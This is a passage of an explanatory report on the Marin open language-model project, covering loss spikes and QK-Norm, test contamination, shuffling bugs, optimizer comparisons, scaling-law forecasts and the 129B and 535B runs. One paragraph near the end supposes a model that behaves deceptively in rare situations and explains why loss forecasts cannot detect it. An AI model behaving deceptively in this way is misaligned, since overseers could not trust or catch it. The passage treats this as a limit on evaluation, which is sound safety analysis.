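The team then tried what it called "necromancy," rebuilding the optimizer's saved state, including the history of update sizes, from the last good checkpoint. Training was stable for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned. This fits *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), which found in experiments on small models that skipping the batches behind a spike and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only postponed the next one.

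Next the team replaced the optimizer with Muon, a newer method that evens out each update to a table of weights across its possible directions. The loss looked better at first, partly because the learning rate was still rising to its full value. The loss then spiked, a little later than before, and eventually climbed steadily. The team admits that it had not tuned Muon properly. Better tuning might not have been enough, because Muon has a related problem. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another language model, describes how scores inside the attention layers grew under Muon until the developers added a separate limit.

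### Normalizing attention

The two lists of numbers that a model multiplies together in attention are a token's query, q, and an earlier token's key, k. With d numbers in each list, the score for the pair is:

score = (q · k) / √d

The model converts the scores for all the earlier tokens into weights that add up to one. The weights determine how much information it takes from each token.

The Llama design doesn't directly limit the size of the queries and keys. Two earlier tokens with scores of 2 and 1 get weights of 73% and 27%, as in the output layer. If all the queries and keys double in length, the scores become 8 and 4, and the weights 98% and 2%. If they triple, the scores become 18 and 9, and the second token gets almost no weight. With queries and keys this large, a small change in the model can switch nearly all its attention between two tokens whose scores are close. This is probably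 how large scores make training unstable.

QK-Norm divides each query and key by its typical size before the comparison:

q ← q / RMS(q), where RMS(q) = √((q₁² + … + q_d²) / d)

Doubling a query now has no effect, because its RMS doubles too. In Marin 32B each list has 128 numbers, so normalization alone limits scores to at most √128, about 11.3. The model usually also learns scale factors that can raise this limit. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) found that the largest scores still grew slowly because of these factors, but then levelled off.

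*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, by Wortsman, Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), had provided good evidence for this remedy two years earlier. It showed that growing attention scores could ruin even small models when the learning rate was high, and that normalizing the queries and keys prevented this. Without the normalization, larger models failed at lower learning rates, so a stable 8B run was weak evidence that a 32B run would be stable. However, the paper studied slow failures, not sudden spikes like Marin's.

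Marin's team went back to step 80,000 and switched to the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, which amounted to adding QK-Norm. The team kept the weights and the optimizer's state, and raised the learning rate from a low value back to its peak over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped because the model had been trained with unnormalized queries and keys, but it recovered after about 6.5 billion tokens according to *Marin 32B Spike Fixing*, or 10 billion according to Marin's later retrospective.

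That is only 200 to 300 steps, and the learning rate was still well below its peak during them. A lower learning rate usually reduces the loss by itself, so the recovery looked faster than it was. But the loss later settled slightly below its old level, and the spikes did not come back.

The restart added QK-Norm to the attention layers and also changed the learning rate, so either change could have stopped the spikes. QK-Norm is the more likely explanation, since the spikes were still absent long after the learning rate had returned to its peak. The attempt with Muon had also begun with a rising learning rate but failed. A restart with the original optimizer, a rising learning rate and no QK-Norm would have been a cleaner test.

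QK-Norm may not be necessary for every large model. The Marin team notes that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without it, perhaps because Meta's other settings were better. QK-Norm also discards much of the information in the lengths of queries and keys. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) points out that a query's length controls how sharply the model focuses, and a key's length controls how strongly a token attracts attention. The paper's alternative keeps this information in a bounded form and reached a lower loss than QK-Norm in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

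### Test questions that lowered the score

At step 160,000 the model had trained on all of Nemotron-CC once, and the team began a 32,000-step cooldown named Bison. The resulting model did well on most tests but scored only 54.7% on GSM8K, a school math test. That was almost 22 points below OLMo 2 32B, the weakest of the models it was compared with. The model did much better when the team put the same questions in a different format.

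The team traced the problem to a file of GSM8K test questions in its copy of Dolmino, a data collection from Ai2. The team had already changed its code to leave the file out, but training used a processed copy of the data that was still on the cluster from before the change. Marin 8B's last cooldown had used the same mathematics collection, so the test questions may have been in its training data too.

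Test questions in the training data normally raise a model's score. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) studied MATH, a set of competition problems, and found that larger models benefited more from the same number of copies. In Marin's case the format got in the way. GSM8K's original solutions contain marks for a calculator, as in this made-up line:

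```
12 - 5 = <<12-5=7>>7
```

The solutions in Dolmino omit the marks and give only `12 - 5 = 7`. Marin used a testing program from EleutherAI whose standard prompt includes the marks. After training on the unmarked solutions, the model gave the marks a very low probability, and the team thinks the unexpected text made its answers worse. The model did better without the marks, which supports this explanation.

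The format can't explain all of the model's weakness in mathematics, because the model also scored only 10.4% on MATH, where the team had no reason to suspect contamination. For a second cooldown, called Mantis, the team replaced Dolmino's mathematics with another collection, MegaMath. The GSM8K score rose to 69.1% and the MATH score to 15.3%. Since MATH also improved, some of the gain on GSM8K probably came from better mathematical text rather than from removing the test questions.

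### A shuffle with a pattern

The first cooldown had another problem. Near step 190,000, the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on separate test texts did not change. Damage to the model should have changed both, so the training text had evidently changed, although the team had not altered the data mix.

The cause was the way Levanter shuffled the data. Levanter must be able to fetch any batch directly, and a stored list of billions of shuffled positions would be unwieldy. It used a formula instead. For a dataset of N items, the item it read at position x was

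p(x) = (a · x + b) mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. As long as a and N have no common factor, the model reads every item exactly once. The number b only sets the starting point.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 documents, of which the first 500 are recipes and the rest are court rulings. With a = 3 and b = 0, the model reads documents 0, 3, 6 and so on, so it sees 167 recipes in a row and then 167 rulings. With a = 387, it would start with documents 0, 387, 774, 161 and 548, which are three recipes and two rulings. A good shuffle therefore depends on a lucky choice of a, and even then, documents read consecutively are always the same distance apart in the dataset. Levanter drew a fixed share of each batch from every dataset, which had hidden the problem in earlier runs.

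For the second cooldown, the team switched to a Feistel shuffle, a method from cryptography. It also computes each position from a formula, but it splits the position into two halves and uses one half to scramble the other over several rounds. Real versions work with binary digits, but a simpler example uses 100 documents, with each position written as two decimal digits, L and R. In each round, R moves to the left, and the new right digit is the last digit of L + (R + k)², where k is a key that changes each round.

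With keys of 1, 4 and 7, the first round turns position 41 into 18, because the 1 moves to the left and the new right digit is 4 + (1 + 1)² = 8. The next two rounds give 85 and then 52, so the model reads document 52. Positions 40, 42 and 43 lead to documents 19, 17 and 96, with no fixed distance between them. Anyone who knows the keys can reverse each round, because the old right digit is still there on the left, so two positions can never lead to the same document.

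A dataset rarely has exactly the right number of items for this. With 70 documents, the program would have to skip any result of 70 or more. *fast lightweight random shuffle functionality fixed* (2013), a programmer's blog post, estimates that a binary version may need to compute up to four positions on average to find a valid one. That still takes little compute, since a shuffle doesn't need the strength of real encryption, as EA's *constant time stateless shuffling* explains.

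The shift in the training loss did not recur in the second cooldown. The losses on all the test texts also improved, though this can't all be attributed to the shuffle because the team had also changed the data. To make these repairs, the team discarded a cooldown of 1.07 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that cooldown took about 2 × 10²³ FLOPs, a third of the compute used to train Marin 8B.

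### Two sets of tests

These are some of the scores from the retrospective, in percent:

| Test | Marin 32B, first cooldown | Marin 32B, second cooldown | OLMo 2 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 tests | 63.0 | 65.2 | 63.2 | 68.1 | 65.1 |
| MMLU | 72.9 | 74.7 | 71.9 | 80.8 | 75.3 |
| MMLU Pro | 41.9 | 45.1 | 42.0 | 57.9 | 49.4 |
| BBH | 55.2 | 59.6 | 56.1 | 67.4 | 61.4 |
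| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 88.9 | 89.4 | 83.0 | 87.7 | 87.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 29.3 | 42.7 | 23.8 | 48.8 | 17.6 |
| GSM8K | 54.7 | 69.1 | 76.4 | 89.3 | 82.0 |
| MATH | 10.4 | 15.3 | 12.7 | 36.3 | 25.8 |

The second cooldown raised the average by 2.2 points and took Marin past OLMo 2 32B, until then the best fully open base model. Marin did better than OLMo 2 on 14 of the 19 tests (74%). Google's account of the run, which uses a larger set of tests, reports 32 of 42 (76%).

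Against Gemma 3 27B, the choice of tests matters more. Marin won 9 of the 19 tests, lost 9 and tied one, but it won 24 of the 42. One of the 9 wins, on HumanEval, also looks doubtful. Gemma scored only 17.6% in Marin's testing program, but Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) reports 62.1% for Gemma and 52.3% for Marin. It also reports 36.8% for Marin on MATH, more than twice Marin's own figure, but the same 69.1% on GSM8K.

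Ai2 released Olmo 3 32B about a month after Marin 32B. On Ai2's tests, Olmo scored much higher in mathematics (61.9 to 49.3) and programming (39.7 to 30.8), while Marin scored slightly higher in general question answering. Marin released its 32B model only as a base model, with no safety tuning or safety evaluation.

### What outsiders contributed

Liang had posted a chart of the run while the loss was still recovering from its spikes, and the replies conflicted. Some people told the team the run was already doomed. Others, including people the team trusted who wrote privately, thought it was probably fine. The team's own experience also suggested that spikes were harmless if the loss recovered quickly, so it continued the run.

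Other developers' results offer some support to both sides. *BioMatrix* (2026), on a model for biology and language, compared checkpoints from before and after brief spikes and found almost no difference in loss on separate test text. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on a 300B model, agrees that spikes of a few steps do little harm but warns that longer ones can reduce a model's test scores almost to chance. Marin's early spikes may have done no lasting damage, but they were a sign of a fault that later did, which the optimists seem to have missed.

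Outside advice doesn't seem to have saved the run. In the retrospective, Marin's team thanks six people by name for advice on the spikes, but the only remedy it credits to any of them, Soldaini's, did not work. The team already knew about QK-Norm from the published work of Google DeepMind and the OLMo team. Ai2 had used it in OLMo 2 32B, the model whose dimensions Marin copied. Marin's team had considered QK-Norm but decided it could do without it, a decision it now attributes to "hubris". Marin probably benefited more from Ai2's openness about its finished model than from the live discussion of Marin's own run.

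The public record is more valuable to the next team than a typical technical report would have been. It shows that Marin 32B trained without QK-Norm for its first 80,000 steps, which readers could not have learned from the finished weights. It also includes the failed remedies and the strange effect of the leaked test questions. A typical report might have described only a model with QK-Norm, a Feistel shuffle and a GSM8K score of 69.1%, and readers could easily have assumed that the developers had planned all this from the start.

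A thorough report written afterwards can include much of this. The K2-Horizon report counts 40 occasions when the developers rewound their largest model to a checkpoint before the latest one. It also describes resuming training from the same checkpoint more than 40 times before going back to an earlier one let the run progress. But readers of such a report see only the failures its developers chose to include. Marin's charts and discussions were public during the run, so outsiders can check the retrospective against them. Such a check shows, for instance, that the team's two accounts of the recovery after QK-Norm differ by 3.5 billion tokens.

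## Testing optimizers and forecasting loss before training

Marin's team never tuned Muon properly when it tried the optimizer on its failing 32B model, so the attempt is weak evidence against Muon. Papers that introduce new optimizers, by contrast, tend to compare a carefully tuned new method with a badly tuned old one, which makes the new one look faster than it is. In 2025 four Stanford researchers in the Marin project, including Hall and Liang, measured how much faster it looks as a result. Marin has since also used small training runs to forecast a large model's loss, and it publishes the forecast before training the model.

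### How a badly tuned rival makes an optimizer look fast

The standard optimizer for language models is AdamW. For each weight w, it keeps a running average of the gradient, m, and of the gradient's square, v. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, each step changes the weight as follows:

w ← w − η · m / √v − η · λ · w

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the weight decay. Dividing by √v makes the steps similar in size for weights with small and large gradients. Developers must also choose the batch size, how quickly old gradients fade from the averages, and how many steps to spend raising the learning rate at the start. They call all these settings hyperparameters.

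Developers of newer optimizers have reported reaching the same loss with half the training that AdamW needs, and in one case with a third. Yet almost everyone training large models kept using AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) traced much of the claimed advantage to poorly tuned AdamW baselines. Several of the earlier papers had copied AdamW's settings from OpenAI's GPT-3, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of about 100 million parameters. Compared with AdamW at the copied settings, an optimizer no better than well-tuned AdamW could therefore have seemed to double the speed of training.

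Giving two optimizers the same settings can make a comparison unfair. Lion, an optimizer that uses less memory than AdamW, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1, so using 0.1 for both would understate Lion's performance. Comparing optimizers before training ends can also mislead, because their loss curves may cross, sometimes more than once, as the learning rate falls at the end of training.

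A comparison can go wrong even when developers tune the baseline. Sophia's developers, who claimed a twofold speedup, had searched for the best learning rate for their baseline, AdamW. But their code did not fully shuffle the training text, which makes AdamW's best rate much lower. When Wen and colleagues shuffled the text properly, Sophia had no significant advantage on models under half a billion parameters.

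### Eleven optimizers, tuned alike

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the models on one, two, four and eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of data, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. The name comes from a 2022 study of how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training data.

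For each optimizer, the researchers began with settings close to those its inventors recommended. They then varied one setting at a time, trying every value on a list and keeping a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this process until no change helped. In one search for AdamW, a longer warmup lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and halving the batch size lowered it to 3.263.

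This was practical only for small models. The researchers ran the full search in six cases, identified the settings whose best values changed with model size or the amount of data, and searched only those settings in six further cases. For the 1.2B models, they fitted a formula that predicts the best settings from model size and the amount of data. A full search for AdamW at 1.2B found settings at most 0.003 better than the formula's.

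They measured an optimizer's speedup over AdamW by comparing how many tokens each needed to reach the same loss. If Muon reaches a certain loss after 10 billion tokens, and the curve fitted to AdamW's results reaches that loss at 13 billion, Muon's speedup is 13 / 10, or 1.3.

| Optimizer | Speedup claimed earlier | Measured, up to 520M parameters | Measured, 1.2B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2 | about 1.3, at most 1.4 | about 1.1 |
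| Soap | 1.4 | about 1.3, at most 1.4 | about 1.1 |
| Mars | 2 | below 1.2 on average | not tested |
| Cautious AdamW | 2 | below 1.2 on average | not tested |
| Sophia | 2 | no significant gain | not tested |

Soap's inventors, whose claim was closest to the measured value, were among the few who had tuned AdamW separately. The faster optimizers in the study, including Muon and Soap, treat each weight matrix as a whole and multiply its gradient by other matrices, while AdamW and the slower optimizers adjust each weight individually.

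The speedup shrank as the models grew, from 1.4-fold to 1.1-fold over a ninefold increase in size. The paper's abstract overstates this decline by calling the speedup "inversely proportional" to model size. The speedup is measured in tokens rather than hours, and Muon and Soap need extra arithmetic at each step. Good software can keep the extra time below 10%, but that could still use up nearly all of a 1.1-fold speedup. The lower loss also did not improve the 1.2B models' test scores. With eight times the Chinchilla amount of data, the AdamW model averaged 67.15% on ten benchmarks and the Muon model 66.98%.

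The speedups of the best optimizers rose with the number of tokens per parameter, though they fell as models grew. Muon was best up to four times the Chinchilla amount of data, but Soap and Kron, a similar method, overtook it at eight times. Many developers train on more data than that, so a test at the Chinchilla amount alone could lead them to pick the wrong optimizer.

From 16 runs, the researchers predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a 7B model trained on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. This is the least certain part of the study. The largest model they trained was about a sixth of that size, and they checked the formula that chose the 1.2B settings against a full search only for AdamW. If the formula is less accurate for Muon, Muon will look slower than it is. According to Dial, Marin later used a variant of Muon for most of the weights in its 535B model.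 The variant also fixes the size of the weights, which the 2025 study did not test, so the choice doesn't contradict the prediction. But it suggests that the team still considered the question open.

Semenov and colleagues, who ran a similar comparison at about the same time, ranked Mars ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues think batch size explains most of the disagreement. On 130M models, Semenov's group used batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while Wen's used at least 400,000. Mars is designed to reduce the noise that small batches cause. If Wen and colleagues are right, the best optimizer depends partly on how many chips a laboratory has, because only large batches keep many chips busy.

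The code and the log of every run are public, so anyone who thinks Wen and colleagues tested a particular optimizer unfairly can look up the settings they tried and the loss each one gave. A reader with only the finished weights could not tell whether the comparison with the AdamW model was fair.

### A scaling law from three small runs

The study used fitted curves to compare optimizers. Developers can also extend such a curve to forecast the loss of a model that nobody has trained yet. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the regularity behind these forecasts: loss falls along a power law as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of data or the computation. A common formula for a model with N parameters and D tokens of fresh text is

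L = E + A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added because the model is finite, and the third is the loss added because the data is finite. The other letters are positive constants that researchers estimate from experiments.

Training takes about C = 6ND FLOPs. With C fixed, a model that is 1% larger can read about 1% less text. At the best division of the budget, the gain from the larger model exactly balances the loss from having less text:

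a · A / Nᵃ = b · B / Dᵇ

The two terms therefore stay in the same proportion as the budget grows. If a and b are equal, so do N and D, and each grows with the square root of C. Both terms then shrink at the same rate, and the formula for the best model at each budget becomes

L = E + K / Cᵍ

where K is another constant and g = a/2, or ab / (a + b) when a and b differ. Taking logarithms of L − E and C turns this curve into a straight line.

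Suppose a laboratory trains the best model it can at each of three budgets and gets losses of 3.50, 3.10 and 2.78. Each budget is ten times the one before. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.32, which is 0.8 times as much. Under the power law, every further drop is again 0.8 times the last:

| Computation (FLOPs) | Loss | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.50 (measured) | |
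| 10¹⁹ | 3.10 (measured) | 0.40 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.78 (measured) | 0.32 |
| 10²¹ | 2.524 (forecast) | 0.256 |
| 10²² | 2.319 (forecast) | 0.205 |
| 10²³ | 2.155 (forecast) | 0.164 |

The drops from 3.50 onwards add up to 0.40 / (1 − 0.8) = 2, so E is 1.5. The exponent g is about 0.097, because 10 to the power of −0.097 is 0.8.

Small errors grow quickly in such a forecast. If the middle run had come out at 3.11 instead of 3.10, the drops would have been 0.39 and 0.33, and the forecast for 10²³ FLOPs would have been 2.065. An error of 0.3% in one small run would have changed the forecast by about 4% and lowered the estimate of E from 1.5 to less than 1. Researchers reduce this problem by fitting the curve to many runs instead of three.

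Like a fair test of optimizers, forecasting with the law depends on careful tuning, and all the models must be tuned equally well. If the laboratory tuned its smallest model carefully and its largest badly, the curve would flatten too early and the predicted loss would be too high.

### Delphi

In 2026 Marin released Delphi, a collection of models made for this purpose. The description of one model, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, divides the project into a recipe that turns a computing budget into a full set of training settings, the models trained with it, and a scaling law fitted to the smaller models. The budgets range from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs.

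At each of the smaller budgets, the team trained models of several sizes to find the best size. Some were deliberately unbalanced in parameters and training tokens. The model that gives the description its name has 6.7 billion parameters but was trained on only 7 billion tokens, about one per parameter. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the largest Delphi model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens, about 25 per parameter. The 6.7-billion-parameter model was probably far too big for its budget, but the team needed such models to see where the loss starts to rise.

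The recipe is meant to keep every model equally well tuned. Its optimizer, AdamH, is a version of Adam that holds the overall size of most tables of weights at its starting value. Weight decay then has nothing to do, so there is one setting fewer to get wrong. The recipe also lowers the learning rate for longer runs, multiplying it by

(2.5 billion / number of tokens)^0.3

For the 628 billion tokens of the largest model, this factor is about 0.19.

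Before that run, the team published a forecast of its final loss, and the actual loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. Hall describes this more broadly, as the ability to predict the performance of models 300 times larger within 0.2%, but the published figure is for the loss of a single run. The factor of 300 most likely compares the largest run with the biggest models used in the fit, at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs each, so all the small runs together would have used more than 1/300 of the largest run's compute.

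The forecast is still very good. On the invented curve above, lowering the loss by 0.2% at 10²³ FLOPs would take about 7% more computation, which equals only a few days of a three-month run. The team also trained models from several random seeds at the three largest budgets. Others can use these to measure how much the loss varies by chance, and so judge how much luck helped the forecast land within 0.2%.

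Outsiders can also redo the fit. Marin published the numbers behind every chart, linked each number to the log of the run it came from, and released programs that rebuild the training text from public sources. Companies such as Alibaba release open-weight models in several sizes, but anyone who fits a curve to those models has to guess whether the company used the same data and equally good settings for each size.

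Marin also used Delphi to forecast test scores, in two steps. The scaling law predicts a gradual measure, such as the probability that a model gives to the right answer. A second curve, fitted to models from outside Marin, converts this into the share of questions answered correctly. Marin needs both steps because scores can stay near chance while the probabilities improve. On a question with four choices, the probability of the right answer might rise from 0.20 to 0.28 to 0.36 as the model grows, while the most likely wrong answer stays at 0.35. The model would get the question right only when the probability reached 0.36. According to Marin, scores on these tests stay close to chance below about 10²¹ FLOPs. The second step adds uncertainty that the 0.2% figure does not include.

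Researchers are also starting to forecast other measurements. *Universal scaling law* (2026) extends forecasting from the final loss to test results and the size of the weights at any point in training. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, which builds on Marin's models, tries to predict the final loss on mathematical text from the early part of a run. It reports the worst error as well as the average, which helps anyone who has to rely on a single forecast.

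### Mixture of experts and the 129B run

The Delphi models are dense, meaning that every token uses all the parameters in their main layers. In a mixture of experts, some layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and each token uses only a few. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) gives the example of a layer with four experts. For each token, a small learned component called the router scores the experts and picks two, and the layer adds their outputs, weighted by the router. If each expert had a billion parameters, the layer would hold four billion but use only two billion for each token.

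The model can therefore hold more parameters for the same amount of arithmetic, but it still has to store all of them. By Wojdyla's figure of 16 bytes per parameter during training, a model with 129 billion parameters needs about two terabytes for its weights, gradients and optimizer state, far more than fits on one chip. Developers spread the experts across many chips, and each token has to go to the chips that hold its experts. Some experts also receive more tokens than others, so some chips may wait or do useless work.

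Marin's first large mixture-of-experts model had 129 billion parameters, of which each token used 16 billion. Marin trained it on a trillion tokens, which by the usual rule took 6 × 16 billion × 1 trillion, or about 10²³ FLOPs. A dense model with 129 billion parameters would have needed about eight times as much compute. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team forecast a loss of 2.252 before launch.

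Hall and Dial both report that the run ended within 1% of the forecast, which puts the final loss between about 2.23 and 2.27. Dial adds that the loss never spiked, unlike Marin 32B's.

Loss changes slowly with computation, so an error of up to 1% in the forecast can correspond to a sizeable difference in computation. On the invented curve, a tenfold increase from 10²² to 10²³ FLOPs lowers the loss by only 7%, and lowering it by another 1% would take about 40% more computation. A run could therefore waste a lot of computing power and still land within 1% of its forecast. The result is close enough to show that nothing went badly wrong, and the test was harder than Delphi's in one respect, because the team had much less experience with mixtures of experts.

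According to Hall, the 129B run was 6.7 times as efficient as the dense Delphi recipe in theory and 3.6 times in practice. The theoretical figure presumably comes from the same kind of calculation that Wen and colleagues used for optimizers, with the Delphi curve used to estimate how much computation a dense model would need to match the 129B model's loss. If a dense model would need 6.7 × 10²³ FLOPs and the 129B run used 10²³, the speedup is 6.7.

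The practical figure would then account for how fast the chips actually ran. Dividing 3.6 by 6.7 gives 0.54, so each chip probably did useful arithmetic at just over half its rate on a dense model. The remaining time went to overhead such as moving tokens between chips. Hall's figure is for Google's TPU v4, and the practical speedup could be quite different on other chips or with better software.

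The 6.7-fold speedup is uncertain. Delphi's largest model used 10²³ FLOPs, so if Marin calculated the speedup this way, nobody has trained the dense model in the comparison, and its loss is extrapolated from the curve. If the true curve had the same shape as the invented one and the extrapolation were off by 1%, the speedup could be anywhere from less than 5 to almost 10.

The comparison is between two whole recipes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of mixture of experts either. For example, the Delphi models kept their learning rate at its peak for most of training, while the 129B model's fell steadily.

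The speedup may also differ at other scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many training improvements help little in small runs and much more in large ones. He illustrates with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a gain of 1.1 times at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 4 times at 10²⁵. In the 2025 study, Muon's advantage instead shrank as models got larger. A developer can't tell from a measurement at a single scale whether a speedup will grow or shrink with scale. Because the recipe is public, other developers can test it at their own scale. They can also use it, which is relevant to whether Marin spreads capability.

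### What a published forecast proves

A researcher who already knows the loss of a large run can make a scaling law match it by leaving out a small run that doesn't fit or by choosing among several formulas, even without meaning to deceive anyone. Publishing the predicted loss before launch, as Marin did with 2.252, rules this out. Open Athena has since published a forecast for the 535B model as well.

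A developer can publish forecasts and still hide failures. For example, a company could publish ten forecasts in obscure places and later draw attention to the two that came true. Marin makes this harder by announcing its large runs in advance and showing their loss live, so people would notice if a run disappeared, or if the team changed the data or extended the run to hit its target. This protection comes from open development more than from the forecast. So far it covers only a handful of large runs, too few to show how often such forecasts fail.

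A team can also make its forecasts easier to meet by publishing a pessimistic number, though readers who treat a miss in either direction as an error won't count a lower loss as a success. Another way is to avoid risky designs. Dial writes that one goal of the 535B run was to show that Marin could train such models predictably, and that a design very different from earlier ones would have needed a larger advantage to justify it. That is sensible for an expensive run, but it means an accurate forecast partly reflects a cautious design.

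Even a perfect forecast of loss would not predict what a model can do. Loss depends on the text as well as the model. Dial notes that one of Marin's later models had a lower loss partly because it was trained on more code, which is easier to predict, so its loss cannot be compared with the 129B model's. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon lowered the loss without improving the test scores, and the RedPajama team's filter experiments had shown a similar mismatch.

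Forecasts of loss are even less informative about dangerous or deceptive behaviour. If a model behaves deceptively in a rare situation that accounts for one token in a million, and its loss on those tokens is higher by 5, a huge amount, its average loss rises by only 0.000005. An error of 0.2% on a loss of 2.2 is almost 900 times larger, so even the most accurate forecast in this field is too imprecise to show the difference. Post-training, which happens after the model reaches the forecast loss, can also change its behaviour a great deal.

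Forecasting such behaviour requires measuring it directly. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) did this with 255 openly released models, trained on three collections of text with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs per model. It used a set of AI risk tests from Anthropic to track how different risks change relative to one another as pretraining grows. The largest of these models used a thousandth of the computation of the largest Delphi model, so the curves would not show any behaviour that first appears in more capable models.

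## Marin 535B and Snowball: open training at larger scale

Marin trained its 32B model with one full-time engineer and borrowed chips. Hall recalls that the team more or less guessed the settings and then found that one person could not watch over a large run on machines that Google might take back at any moment. Jeff Hammerbacher of Open Athena offered to take Marin in and pay for a larger staff. By September 2026 the enlarged team had built a program called Iris to schedule work on computers around the world, trained a model called Snowball, and started on the 535B model.

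### Who runs Marin and who pays for it

Open Athena, rather than Stanford, now employs all the engineers who work full time on Marin and keep its training runs going. Liang is still a Stanford professor and Stanford researchers still take part, but Marin is now a Stanford project mainly in its origins and academic leadership.

The project also depends less on individuals. Hall missed the preparations for the 535B run because of a family holiday and then a tropical fever, and the team launched it without him, which would have been impossible a year earlier.

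Marin has become less dependent on chip makers technically but not financially. In the summer of 2026, the team moved all its software from Google's TPUs to Nvidia GPUs at CoreWeave, a cloud company, so it should now be able to use either kind of chip if someone pays for it. So far, only Google and the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation have paid. The foundation is legally separate from Nvidia, Huang's company, but its grant covers only about a year of computing.

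A donor can't do much to bias results that anyone can check, and can't take back code that is already public. It could influence what Marin works on next, or end the large runs by not renewing the grant.

### A model built to a deadline

The 535B model is a mixture of experts, and each token uses about 23 billion of its parameters, or 4%. By the usual rule, training it on 18 trillion tokens took

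6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

The rule leaves out some of the arithmetic in attention, so the true figure is somewhat higher. For Snowball and the 129B model, the rule gives almost exactly the totals Dial reports.

| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Tokens | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 12.75 trillion | 6 × 10²³ |
| Marin 32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
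| Marin 129B | 129 billion | 16 billion | 1 trillion | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| Snowball | 67 billion | 2 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Marin 535B | 535 billion | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Despite its size, the new model took only about twice as much computation as Marin 32B. The team had meanwhile learned to use computation much more efficiently. According to Feuer, Snowball's base model beats Marin 32B on the tests the team published with the older model, using a tenth of the FLOPs.

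The team received 768 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs in July 2026 and wanted the best model it could get by December. Dial allowed about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 in reserve. Every week before the launch, the team asked whether spending another week speeding up the software would save at least a week of training. With 80 days of training ahead, that work would have to make the run about 10% faster to justify the delay.

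Training began in the second half of August and ended on 5 November, almost four weeks before the planned 1 December. Over those eleven weeks, each GPU must have averaged nearly 500 trillion useful operations per second, roughly a fifth of what Nvidia advertises for 16-bit arithmetic. Levanter had reached 35% to 54% of peak speed on TPUs, though with dense models, which need much less communication between chips.

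Several design choices reduce this traffic or the amount of arithmetic. Each expert layer has 384 experts, and the router picks eight for each token. Two more experts process every token. The model compresses each token's data to half its length before sending it to the eight chosen experts, so the chips have less to send. The router also corrects for popular experts so that each of the 384 gets close to an equal share, one token in 48.

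Attention also takes less compute. In three of every four layers, each token attends only to the last 2,048 tokens, while in the fourth it attends to all the text before it. For the last token of a 65,536-token text, 48 full-attention layers would require about 3.1 million comparisons. With 36 short-range layers and 12 full ones, it takes about 860,000, or 27% as many.

Other choices were based on earlier failures. From the start, the 535B model used QK-Norm, the likely fix for Marin 32B's spikes, with a fixed multiplier of 1.3 instead of learned scale factors.

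The team also gave up the open-ended schedule of Marin 8B. It raised the learning rate over the first 1% of training and then lowered it in a straight line to 5% of its peak. It set the peak with a formula fitted to smaller runs:

rate = 0.087571 × T^(−0.3461) × h^(−0.3448) × √B

T is the number of training tokens, h is the width of the model (6,144 numbers per token) and B is the number of tokens in a batch (46.1 million). The formula gives a learning rate of about 0.00076 for the few parts of the model that use a form of Adam, such as the output layer. For most of the weights, which use a variant of Muon, the team multiplied this rate by 13/3 to get 0.0033. The formula would lower both rates by 21% for a run twice as long, so the team had to decide the length of the run before starting it.

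### Faults found before the launch

Dial worried most about problems nobody had thought of. In the month before launch, he tried to use the new hardware as much as possible and look through many charts by hand, including ones he had no particular reason to check.

This uncovered a rare fault in a calculation that the software divided among several GPUs. In about one run in ten, the weights of the output layer suddenly collapsed at about one step in 10,000. A short test would usually have missed it. The full run had about 390,000 steps, so the fault could have occurred dozens of times if that run had been affected.

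A second fault appeared only when the team trained a small model at higher learning rates than planned. The team's optimizer for most of the weights holds their overall size fixed, and the team had done the same for the embedding, the table that turns each token into numbers. At the planned learning rate, the largest spike in the embedding's gradient was about six times the typical value, which looked harmless. The largest spike rose to 60 times the typical value at 1.2 times the planned rate, and to 700 times at 1.4 times the planned rate. The planned rate was evidently close to the point where spikes grow sharply, so the team went back to an ordinary optimizer for the embedding.

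The team kept the z-loss penalty, the remedy for Marin 8B's slowly rising loss, after trying long runs without it in which the loss diverged. The new optimizer keeps the output layer's weights at a fixed size, but a scale factor just before that layer kept growing and raised the scores anyway.

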